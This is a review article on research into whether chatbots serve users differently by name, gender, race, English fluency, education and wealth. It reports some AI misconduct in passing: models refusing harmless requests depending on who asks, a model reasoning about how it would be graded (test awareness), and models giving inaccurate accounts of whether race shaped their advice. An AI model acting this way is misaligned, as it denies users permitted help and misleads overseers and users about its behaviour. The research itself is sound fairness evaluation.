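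The researchers replayed only the first message of each chat, because a user's second message depends on the chatbot's first answer and might make no sense after a different one.

To test for gender differences, researchers used 15 women's names and 15 men's names. Each is very common in the United States, and at least 98% of the people who have it are of the same gender. Another 320 names suggested both a gender and a racial or ethnic group (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). The researchers supplied the name through ChatGPT's Memory or through custom instructions, a profile that users can write for themselves.

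GPT-4o rated the answers, partly because the chats were private. In early trials, the researchers gave it the group each answer had gone to, and it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so even after they swapped the group labels, so its two ratings contradicted each other.

The researchers then hid which group had received each answer. They showed GPT-4o a request with two answers and asked which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither. They showed it each pair in both orders because the order affected its choice.

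The researchers removed refusals and compared refusal rates separately, because random refusals can make a low rate of stereotyping hard to detect. If a chatbot refuses 1% of requests at random, about 2% of pairs will contain one refusal and one answer. If the rater called all of these harmful, the researchers would need about 80,000 pairs to detect a true stereotype rate of 0.1%.

### What the study found

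The study found no significant difference in answer quality across names. GPT-4o scored GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Average scores for men's and women's names differed by less than 0.1%, and average scores for the racial groups differed by at most 0.15%.

This is good evidence that names alone didn't cause a large gap in quality, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because GPT-4o had no answer key and would miss any mistake it would have made itself.

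Harmful gender stereotypes were rare, with a net rate below 0.1% for every model on random requests. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks and highest on story writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. In GPT-4o mini's answers, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as stereotypes, so chance explains little of the pattern.

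A few requests can be badly affected even when the average is low. If one request in 500 had the ECE score of 0.43 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.086%, also below 0.1%. Few users would be affected, but those who sent that request would get quite different help depending on their names.

The researchers also compared four of the models with earlier versions from before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer. Across 19 tasks and samples, stereotype rates in the earlier versions were roughly 3 to 12 times as high. Later training removed most of the stereotyping that this test could detect.

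GPT-4o also checked for differences that weren't necessarily harmful. It judged that the answer to the woman's name used more general, layman-friendly language in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. It rated answers to men's names as more technical, also by about three percentage points. Stories written for users with female names had female main characters somewhat more often.

No one could notice a three-point difference in technical language from a single chat. It could still matter to women who want technical answers when they ask for help with code, though the study didn't measure effects on users.

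Stereotype rates were generally lower for race than for gender. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users might welcome that, but a name is a poor guide to what someone wants to eat.

Other profiles stated a trait directly, for example "I have a hearing impairment. I live in Canada." Profiles that mentioned a hearing or visual impairment produced little measured bias on most tasks but more in career advice, which a test using only names would have missed.

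### Can a language model judge stereotypes?

These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so Eloundou and colleagues checked it against human judgement. They chose about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison and had 40 online workers rate each pair. They also tried other language models as raters, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

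| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's ratings are reasonably trustworthy for gender but not for Hispanic and White names, so the low rates of racial stereotypes deserve less confidence. The researchers concluded that models from other companies did not agree with human raters substantially more often than GPT-4o did. This holds for most of the table, but Llama did much better on the Hispanic comparison.

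Even the correlation for gender may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs from across the range of ratings, which tends to raise a correlation. Almost all real pairs are rated close to zero, where a slight stereotype is harder to distinguish from none.

The correlation between GPT-4o's and people's judgments of which answer used simpler language was also weak, at 0.48. In one case, GPT-4o rated an explanation of a grammar mistake as certainly simpler than a quick correction, while 55% of people chose the correction. The three-point differences in technical language are therefore tentative.

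### Newer models

All six models are old, but OpenAI still uses a version of the test on newer ones. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes conversations in which the user gives a name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test has more than 600 prompts, and GPT-4o rates the answers for harmful gender stereotypes. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, or slightly better.

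OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the rate of bias in normal use. That adjustment may not suit a newer model, whose stereotypes could appear on different prompts. Comparisons between the newer models don't depend on the adjustment, since OpenAI divides all their scores by the same number.

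The test is also much narrower than the original study. It covers only gender stereotypes, leaving out race and the quality of answers. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test, still with GPT-4o as the rater. People checked GPT-4o's ratings on answers from 2024 models, and it could agree with people less often on answers from models much more capable than itself.

Newer models may also recognise a test. The GPT-5.6 card reports that the model sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded, but did so very rarely when OpenAI simulated ordinary use. The card doesn't report whether the model did this in the fairness test. Replaying real requests, as the original study did, reduces the risk that a model behaves better only because it has noticed the test.

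### Guessing the user from the answer

Researchers can also detect unequal treatment without having to define a stereotype. They train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to predict a user's group from the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot answers men and women in the same way, its answers should not reveal whether a man or a woman asked. A classifier that does better than chance on new answers therefore shows that the chatbot is treating the groups differently in some way. Mougan and colleagues' test of equal treatment uses the same idea, but applies the classifier to explanations of a model's predictions.

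Researchers have run similar tests on librarians. In a 2006 study, emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names got less complete and less courteous replies from library reference services.

Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, had six models answer emails in the role of a librarian. They found no sign that answers varied by race or ethnicity, but one model showed minor stereotyping of women. The models did adapt their formality and vocabulary to the user's position at the university, such as student or professor. The researchers considered this appropriate, but a classifier that detects such differences can't determine whether they are helpful or harmful.

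*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) extended the test to public libraries, using three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B. The emails asked, for example, how to upload a résumé or how a university's sports teams got their name. Each email's signature suggested one of two sexes and one of six racial or ethnic categories. Each model wrote 2,500 answers for university libraries and 2,500 for public ones.

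The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the 50 most common content words in the answers, leaving out titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." that would have revealed the user's sex. They trained each classifier on four batches of answers and tested it on a fifth, rotating the batches so that each was used for testing.

The best classifier for race was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than chance (16.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. For sex, where chance is 50%, only Llama's answers for university libraries gave significant results, with two classifiers reaching 53.6% and 55.8% accuracy.

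The explanation was that Llama opened with "Dear" and the user's name more often when answering women (66.1% of answers) than men (48.4%). No other word met the researchers' threshold for an important difference, and no word met it in Llama's answers for public libraries. Using "Dear" more often with women hardly harms anyone, though it resembles older habits of addressing women more politely.

The classifiers were not very sensitive. Guessing "woman" whenever an answer began with "Dear" and a name, and "man" otherwise, would have been right about 59% of the time, more often than any classifier in the study. The classifiers could therefore have missed a difference spread thinly over many words.

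Wang and colleagues call their method a "first screen" because two answers can use the same words and still differ in accuracy, depth or the quality of the sources they recommend. One of their emails asked for a city's population in 1963 and 1993. If one group regularly got the wrong figures, a classifier that counts only common words would not detect it. A company that passes this screen still has to check the facts in the answers, for example by asking questions with known answers, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did.

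### What names leave out

Changing only the name makes the comparison fair but limits what it can detect. People in different groups tend to write differently and ask about different things. If a chatbot gives worse answers to requests in a certain dialect, replaying a request in standard English under another name won't reveal it.

Wang and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models described African Americans positively when the group was named, but matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements.

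Some names are also weak cues. The OpenAI study's list for Asian women includes An, In, Loan and My, which are also ordinary English words, so a model may not have associated them with Asian women. A low rate of racial stereotypes could partly mean that the models didn't pick up the cue.

Stereotype rates also depend on where the name appears. In the OpenAI study, they were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from custom instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's standard text for custom instructions tells the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

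Testers can use real messages from different groups instead, which would capture dialect and topic. They then have to separate the chatbot's treatment of users from differences in what people ask, as *AI Financial Advice* did.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Many papers use the term "counterfactual fairness" for tests that swap a name or a group. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, starts from 1,508 combinations of a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity in gay men and straight men, and uses software to write pairs of prompts that differ in the group. Such prompts are often about the group itself, so the test may provide little evidence of how a model treats the person asking.

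The term originally had a more demanding meaning. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), where a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with everything that would have followed from that. In symbols,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a).$$

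Here $\hat{Y}$ is the system's decision, $A$ is the protected attribute and $X$ is the other information the system has about the person. $U$ stands for background facts that the attribute doesn't influence. $A \leftarrow a'$ means changing the attribute to $a'$ and working out all the consequences, including changes to $X$.

Suppose Maria tells a chatbot that she has seven years' experience and asks whether to apply for a senior job. She spent two years at home with a child. We assume that if she had been a man, she would have kept working and now have nine years' experience. The chatbot could follow either of two rules.

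| Years needed for "apply" | Maria, 7 years | Same message signed Mario, 7 years | Maria if she had been a man, 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for everyone | Don't apply | Don't apply | Apply |
| 6 for women, 8 for men | Apply | Don't apply | Apply |

The name test and the causal test can give opposite results for the same advice. With a single threshold of eight years, the chatbot passes the name test but fails the causal test. Using the lower threshold for women reverses both results.

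The causal definition covers disadvantages that a name test leaves out, but it isn't always the better guide. If employers really reject everyone with less than eight years' experience, telling Maria to apply would waste her time.

This definition is also hard to apply, because someone has to specify how being a woman affected Maria's career, and nobody can observe the life she would have had as a man. One way to satisfy the definition is to use only facts that the protected attribute doesn't influence. For a chatbot, that could exclude a user's job history, interests and writing style, which it often needs in order to help.

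The name test is more practical for most checks of a chatbot, and testers can extend it without a full causal model. They can rewrite one request in several dialects or levels of English, then check whether the answers contain the same facts. Speakers of each dialect would need to confirm that the rewrites sound natural and keep the original meaning.

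## Do chatbots serve some users worse than others?

Chatbots serve some users worse than others, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the task and how the model gets information about the user. The largest gaps appeared in experiments that gave models from 2023 and 2024 invented user biographies. Tests of newer models have found weaker answers to prompts in less fluent English and lower salary targets for women.

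### Accuracy

The main evidence on accuracy comes from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment with user biographies. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. One biography is of Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist who plays the violin. Another is of Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, and writes in broken English about his love of fishing and old cars.

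The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers, and accuracy fell most for users who were both. Results on the science questions were more uneven. This table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly in an experiment that varied only the user's schooling and country.

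| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| Highly educated American | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Less educated American | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Less educated Iranian | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Claude's fell by 4 points for the less educated American and 26 points for the less educated Iranian, so the two traits together lowered accuracy far more than either did alone. Some of that drop comes from questions Claude declined to answer, since refusals don't count as correct. Llama did badly with every biography, and almost as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Including a biography seems to have affected Llama more than the biography's content did.

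The prompt may also have left it unclear whether the models should answer the user or speak as him, because the biography came directly before the question with no explanation. Some of Claude's replies read as if Claude were the villager, including one about investing: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Poole-Dayan and colleagues list this among their examples of condescending or mocking language. A real user could well find it insulting, but playing Alexei by mistake is a different fault from giving him a worse answer because of his background. Role-play can't explain all the replies, since some address Alexei by name.

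Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study in 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024 that their makers have since replaced. Later researchers have used the design for other purposes. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), for example, pairs real questions from an eating disorder support forum with biographies that vary the user's weight, gender and race. It rates the safety of answers from three newer models, so it can't show whether current models still get science questions wrong more often for people like Alexei. The smoking test by Yousefi and colleagues did use models available in 2026, but the users who got fewer facts were mostly self-described experts.

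### Less fluent English

A user's English can affect a chatbot's answer even when the prompt includes no biography of the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. The translations followed a rubric that teachers use to mark learners' essays, which gives 1 to 4 points each for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. The researchers sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 models that anyone can download, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

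The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but their answers tended to be poorly organised when the request was, and to use a limited vocabulary when the request did. This is a particular problem for people who ask a chatbot to draft an email because they don't trust their own English.

Less fluent requests also got worse answers overall. Each extra point on one of the rubric's scales went with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality, depending on the scale. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is the same at every level, a request rated 4 instead of 1 on the scale with the largest effect would get an answer scoring 0.42 points higher, about the same difference as a hundredfold increase in the model's size.

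Some of this gap isn't unfair treatment. Requests get the lowest content score when they are vague, off-topic or too thin to evaluate, and a human adviser would struggle with them too. The effect of mechanics is more worrying, because it was one of the two strongest and a misspelled request usually contains the same information as a correct one. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still made a difference when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Oddly, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

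The experiment has two main weaknesses. A model imitating learners wrote the less fluent requests, and real learners may make different mistakes. The rating model's scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

### Refusals

Early versions of ChatGPT refused some requests more or less often depending on who seemed to be asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each after a short introduction from an imaginary user. They chose requests that the model refused only sometimes, such as asking how to cheat on a test or how to argue for a political position.

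Refusals varied most clearly with the user's politics. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative positions 76% of the time when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. It refused requests for liberal positions 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. Its refusals to women, younger people and Black users resembled its refusals to liberals, so it seemed to infer people's politics from other traits. Refusal rates also varied with the user's favourite American football team, and were consistently high for fans of the Los Angeles Chargers.

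Women, younger users and Asian Americans also got more refusals when they asked for dangerous or illegal information, but this evidence is weaker. ChatGPT wrote the introductions in sets of five, and two sets for the same racial group could produce significantly different refusal rates on these requests. The gaps between groups may therefore partly reflect the details of particular introductions. Some of the younger users were 13 to 17, and a chatbot may have good reason to be more careful with them.

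Later models refuse much less, though not in every case. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to classify texts as a member of one of 15 groups would, for example by rating how offensive a Muslim person would find a text. The models refused these harmless requests 14.7% of the time on average. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%. Without the two Llama 2 models, the average would be about 5%. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma models, from under 0.2% in the first generation to 13% for one model in the second.

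Averaged over that task and a similar one about politeness, the models refused 14.7% of prompts that mentioned a Black person, 12.3% that mentioned a white person and 4.3% that mentioned a man. The choice of model mattered most, then the task, then the group. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas.

These prompts mention a group without saying that the user belongs to it. A model that refuses to guess how a Black person would rate a text may be avoiding a generalisation about race, and the high refusal rate for white people fits this explanation. The study is therefore better evidence of how models handle the subject of race than of how they treat Black or white users.

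### Salary advice

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) used 86,000 queries to test AI advice on negotiating a job offer. In the first experiment, otherwise identical candidates stated their gender and asked open-ended questions. The average recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men.

The second experiment tested four models and signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The gap averaged $5,820, though Born and colleagues caution that this figure depends on how much weight each model gets. The gaps were small to medium relative to the ordinary spread of the answers. The models also suggested a wider negotiating range for men. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest and highest acceptable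 salaries were about $60,600 apart for men and $53,700 apart for women.

The models then ranked 25 job terms a candidate could negotiate, from most to least important. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. In the open-ended experiment, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, although there was nothing about children in the prompts. The researchers also asked 500 American adults which of the 25 terms they associated with a family's breadwinner and which with its caregiver. The models' priorities for men and women matched these associations closely, with a correlation of 0.71.

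A lower salary target probably doesn't serve a woman's interests when she has the same qualifications as a man and is applying for the same job. The other priorities are harder to judge, since many people want flexible hours and no single item on the list is bad advice. But the women in these prompts had given no sign of wanting flexibility more than the men did.

The study didn't test whether anyone follows the advice, and a candidate who asks for more won't necessarily get it. It covered only American jobs and English prompts, and the second experiment used only names common among white people. Still, the models are recent, and the gap was in the same direction in all of them.

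### Financial advice

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) reports much larger percentage gaps, but they are harder to interpret. The dataset contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from imaginary Indians who differed in traits such as gender, caste, education and home district. The prompts did not include the person's finances, so GPT-4o had to estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after the person followed its advice.

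In the prompts without caste or district, GPT-4o's estimates of these resources averaged 265,000 rupees for men and 165,000 for women, a gap of 60%. After the advice, the averages were 387,000 and 264,000, a gap of 47%. A few very large estimates inflate these averages. For instance, GPT-4o estimated that 70-year-olds were about 50 times as wealthy as 25-year-olds. The medians, which extreme values hardly affect, were 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women before the advice, a gap of 8%, and 120,000 and 100,000 afterwards, a gap of 20%.

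GPT-4o's estimates also varied by caste. India's official categories for disadvantaged groups include Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. On average, the estimates for people in these categories were 73,000 to 114,000 rupees lower than for people in the General category. When a prompt didn't mention caste, GPT-4o gave roughly the same estimates as for the General category.

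Assuming that women have less money isn't bad service in itself, because the estimates broadly follow real inequalities in India and users can correct a wrong guess by stating their finances. Worse advice would be more serious. According to a second model's comparison of the answers, men more often got suggestions about investing and entrepreneurship, and women about saving, home-based work and basic financial literacy. In one example from SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026), GPT-4o suggested a mutual fund to a man and a recurring deposit or post office savings scheme to a comparable woman.

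People who reviewed 200 of the second model's judgements agreed with 97% of them. However, a simple keyword count showed little difference in the topics that men's and women's answers covered. Mahajan also sent each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much two answers to the same person would have differed by chance.

When the prompts named the person's district, the average gap after the advice fell to 8%. Mahajan infers that GPT-4o relies less on gender when the prompt includes where someone lives. Another explanation is that the district prompts covered fewer ages. The paper's breakdown lists only one age for them, while the gender-only prompts ranged from 18 to 70. Gender gaps were especially large at 70, so leaving out older people could have shrunk the average even if the district made no difference.

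GPT-4o is also an old model, and results from it may not apply to others. SmarterArticles describes research by the economists Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson that covered 33 models. On average, the share of savings that the models recommended putting into stocks differed by 1.8 percentage points between men and women, or $180 for someone with $10,000 to invest.

### Tone

A chatbot can give two users the same advice in different tones. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, with 30 requests from each of eight kinds of user, who differed in age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused any request. The researchers counted polite words, negative words and hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", and used software to score how positive each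 answer sounded.

GPT-4 used 0.73 to 0.77 hedging words per 100 words when answering young men, compared with 0.40 when answering older American-born women. Llama's answers to older immigrant women sounded less positive than its answers to young immigrant men.

These differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared every pair of user types on four measures for both models, a total of 224 comparisons. Even if identity had no effect, about 11 of these would look statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the researchers didn't correct for this. They also collected only one answer per prompt. They describe their results as a starting point for further research.

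Even if the hedging gap is real, it amounts to about one extra hedging word in every two or three answers. It also isn't clear which users it would harm. Young men might find the advice less convincing, but career advice is often uncertain, and hedging can make it more accurate.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several causes for these gaps, mostly on indirect evidence. Training text is the most likely source of the gender stereotypes. People often write about women as caregivers and men as earners, and models learn these associations. The models' negotiating priorities match Americans' ideas about breadwinners and caregivers, which supports this explanation. OpenAI's study of user names also supports it, since models stereotyped users several times as often before reinforcement learning as after it. But Born and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the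 effects of training text from the effects of later training or a company's instructions to its model.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the people who rate answers during training may also be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, which could teach a model to give less educated users wrong answers they are likely to agree with. If so, answers to these users should worsen most on questions about popular misconceptions. This was true of GPT-4 and Llama 3, which gave less educated users significantly worse answers to the TruthfulQA questions that target models' weaknesses, but not to the others. The explanation fits Claude less well. Its accuracy for the less educated Iranian fell by 12 points on TruthfulQA but by 26 on the science questions, which rarely have a popular wrong answer to agree with.

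Claude may also have refused out of caution toward users who seemed less able. In one refusal, it said that a question seemed beyond "the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to mislead the user. But a model's stated reasons are weak evidence, and the refusal rates don't point to a general caution toward people with little schooling. Claude refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreigners but 3.0% from less educated Americans, slightly fewer than when it was given no user biography.

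Some of Claude's refusals to less educated users from Iran or Russia, on topics such as nuclear power, weapons and the September 11 attacks, look more like suspicion of foreigners than doubt about their ability. But highly educated foreigners got about as many refusals as users with no biography, so nationality alone doesn't explain the pattern. Nobody has established why the combination of foreign nationality and less education triggered the refusals.

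Models also tend to match the style of the text they receive. This could explain why disorganised requests get disorganised answers, and why Claude sometimes wrote in Alexei's broken English. A model could do this without having learned anything negative about either user.

Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would help separate these causes. OpenAI has done this for gender stereotypes, but none of the studies of accuracy and refusals described here did.

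### Do invented biographies exaggerate the problem?

The main objection to this research is that few people describe their village and hobbies before asking a science question. If models respond mainly to introductions like these, the experiments exaggerate how differently users are treated in ordinary use. OpenAI's name study supports the objection, since it found almost no difference in answer quality when only the user's name changed.

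In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which cue indicates a user's age, gender or race. They gave seven models the same 1,666 questions with six different cues, including a name, a direct statement such as "I am female", and an earlier conversation between a real person and a chatbot. The questions covered eight tasks, such as giving medical advice and judging personal disputes from a Reddit forum, which made 24 combinations of task and trait.

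A direct statement in the user's message led to statistically significant differences between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. Real conversations led to such differences in nine, and a name in the system prompt (the instructions that a model receives before the user's message) in only one. Some of the differences were substantial. When users stated their age, for example, models advised older people to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often than younger people, though that may be appropriate for some symptoms.

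These results support the objection, but they also show that artificial cues can make the wrong group appear worse off. Real conversations made a difference in nine combinations, and at least one other cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. On the Reddit disputes, models tended to be more accurate for Black users than for white users when the cue was a conversation, and less accurate when the users stated their race. Weeber and colleagues therefore recommend testing several cues before claiming that a model is biased.

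Real conversations are a more natural cue to a user's demographics, but they make it harder to identify why answers differ. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) placed conversations from a collection by 1,396 people before high-stakes questions, such as whether the user qualifies for a government benefit. If the answers differ between groups, the cause may be the conversations' topics, which Neplenbroek and colleagues found to matter more than the user's demographics.

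The small effects of names are also limited evidence, because models may not connect a name with a group. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B mostly guessed that users were white unless they stated their race. Names don't always have small effects, either. A name and matching pronouns were enough to change salary targets by thousands of dollars. The pronouns made the cue stronger, and the task made bias easier to detect, because a salary gap shows up clearly in an average of thousands of numbers. A similar bias in ordinary prose might be too subtle for a rating model to detect.

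Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested several more realistic biographies than Alexei's, adapted from PhD students' web pages, and these produced much smaller gaps. Claude answered 78% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly without a biography, 76% for an Iranian man and 72% for an Iranian woman. For Chinese students, its accuracy rose to 81% or 82%. Claude's 26-point drop on the science questions is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical foreign user would experience.

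But people often tell chatbots about themselves when they want advice, and a chatbot with a memory may keep using those details. For these users, the experiments that state a user's background directly may be fairly realistic. Users can choose not to mention their nationality or schooling, but they can't easily hide weak English, so the gap for less fluent writing may be the hardest of the measured gaps to avoid in everyday use.

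## When is adapting answers to the user unfair?

Adapting an answer is unfair when a system puts its guess about the user ahead of what they asked for, or when the guess leaves them worse off. Much adaptation does neither. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas doesn't want the same list as everyone else, and someone who has asked for short answers shouldn't get long ones. Giving every user identical text would make a chatbot less useful to nearly everybody.

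### Should a system adapt at all?

Researchers have often assumed an answer to this question without stating it. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) named the two opposing assumptions. *Invariance* means that a fair system behaves identically for all social groups, and *adaptation* means that its behaviour should vary between them. To find out what people expect, they asked 491 people in the United States to judge the short replies that email and chat programs suggest.

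Participants disagreed about whether replies should adapt to the user. They were more willing to let replies adapt to a casual writing style than to a name, and similar shares said replies should "never" and "always" adapt to African American English. Supporters of adaptation mentioned manners and culture. One worried that someone from Eritrea might not understand "cool" as slang. Opponents worried about false assumptions, since "Daddy" can mean a father or a romantic partner. Some also found it "creepy" when a system guessed correctly from indirect hints.

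Most of these names and dialects belonged to the person who had sent the message, not to the user, who was choosing a reply. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how people want a chatbot to treat them. But some participants suggested letting users choose, for instance from a menu of pronouns, which would also work for chatbots.

### Asking and guessing

A request can reveal who a user is even if the user doesn't want that to affect the answer. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tried to separate wanted from unwanted adaptation, using about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others stated it, as in "keep in mind, I am Black", or only hinted at it, for example by mentioning volunteer work with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The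 researchers looked up the racial make-up of the places that seven models recommended.

Users who stated their race and users who only hinted at it both got recommendations that shifted toward places with more people of their race. Statements had a larger effect than hints, and dialect alone had very little. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants the answer to reflect that, and may be pleased to hear about historically Black colleges. But someone who mentions volunteering may only be describing their record.

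The models gave unreliable answers when users asked whether race had influenced the advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods with an average of 12.5% Black residents when the request gave no sign of race. The average was 17.1% for Black users whom it told that race had played no part.

Removing every sign of race didn't make the advice neutral. White users were recommended much the same places to live whether or not they mentioned their race, because the default answers already resembled those given to users who said they were white. Other users had to disclose their race to get places that matched it as closely. The share of residents who are of the user's own race is a crude measure of a good recommendation, but the result suggests that a single default answer can fit some groups better than others.

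A model can also let its guess about a user's identity override what the user has said. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated conversations in which a user stated a gender, race, age or social class and then discussed topics that people associate with a different group. In one example, a man asks about clothing design and the model comes to treat him as a woman. The researchers examined the internal activity of three small models and found such shifts for gender in all three. They could largely correct the shifts by adjusting that activity toward the stated identity. Neplenbroek's later study with Sarti found that models were poor at inferring users' traits from one earlier conversation, so simulated conversations full of stereotypes may exaggerate how often this happens.

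It may be hard to get the adaptation users want without also getting stereotyping. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that, among the speech-processing models it tested, those that adapted more to a speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype more when not asked to adapt. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) finds that real chat histories partly offset the stereotyping that demographic labels produced, and suggests that an assistant should remember a person's conversations instead of such labels.

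Even an assistant's memory of conversations can fill up with guesses about the user. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present. Another model checked each claim the 12 models made about the user. On average, 10.5% of the claims were stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis. The combined rate was 59% when models had to describe the user's apartment, a task that invites invention, but it was still 27% for choosing the present, which a real user might well ask for. If an assistant stores such a claim, it may later treat the guess as something the user said.

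### Wealth and the price of a flight

The largest test of unrequested adaptation concerns money. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments in which 13 models acted as personal agents and recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. In each domain, the agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and picked five. The flights cost $91 to $883.

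The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, by combining two versions of each of five traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Sixteen were wealthy and sixteen were struggling financially, and the two groups had the same mix of the other four traits. They all made the same requests, none of which mentioned income. Depending on the experiment, the agent had no information about Alex, was shown a profile, could look one up, or could read an inbox of ten emails. Nobody told it to take wealth into account.

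The main measure is the gap in average price between the two groups:

$$\Delta = E[p(r) \mid \text{wealthy}] - E[p(r) \mid \text{poor}].$$

Here $r$ is a list of five recommendations, $p(r)$ is the average price on that list, and $E$ is the average for the group. If wealthy users' lists averaged $350 and poor users' lists $200, the gap would be $150. These are some of the gaps when agents could look up the whole profile:

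| Model | Flights | Insurance (per month) | Doctoral programmes (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | No reliable result |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with reliable results, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, and the insurance it recommended to wealthier users cost about $3,400 a year more. Models didn't always steer users after seeing their financial data. GPT-5-nano looked up Alex's finances in 87% of trials, but its flight recommendations barely changed.

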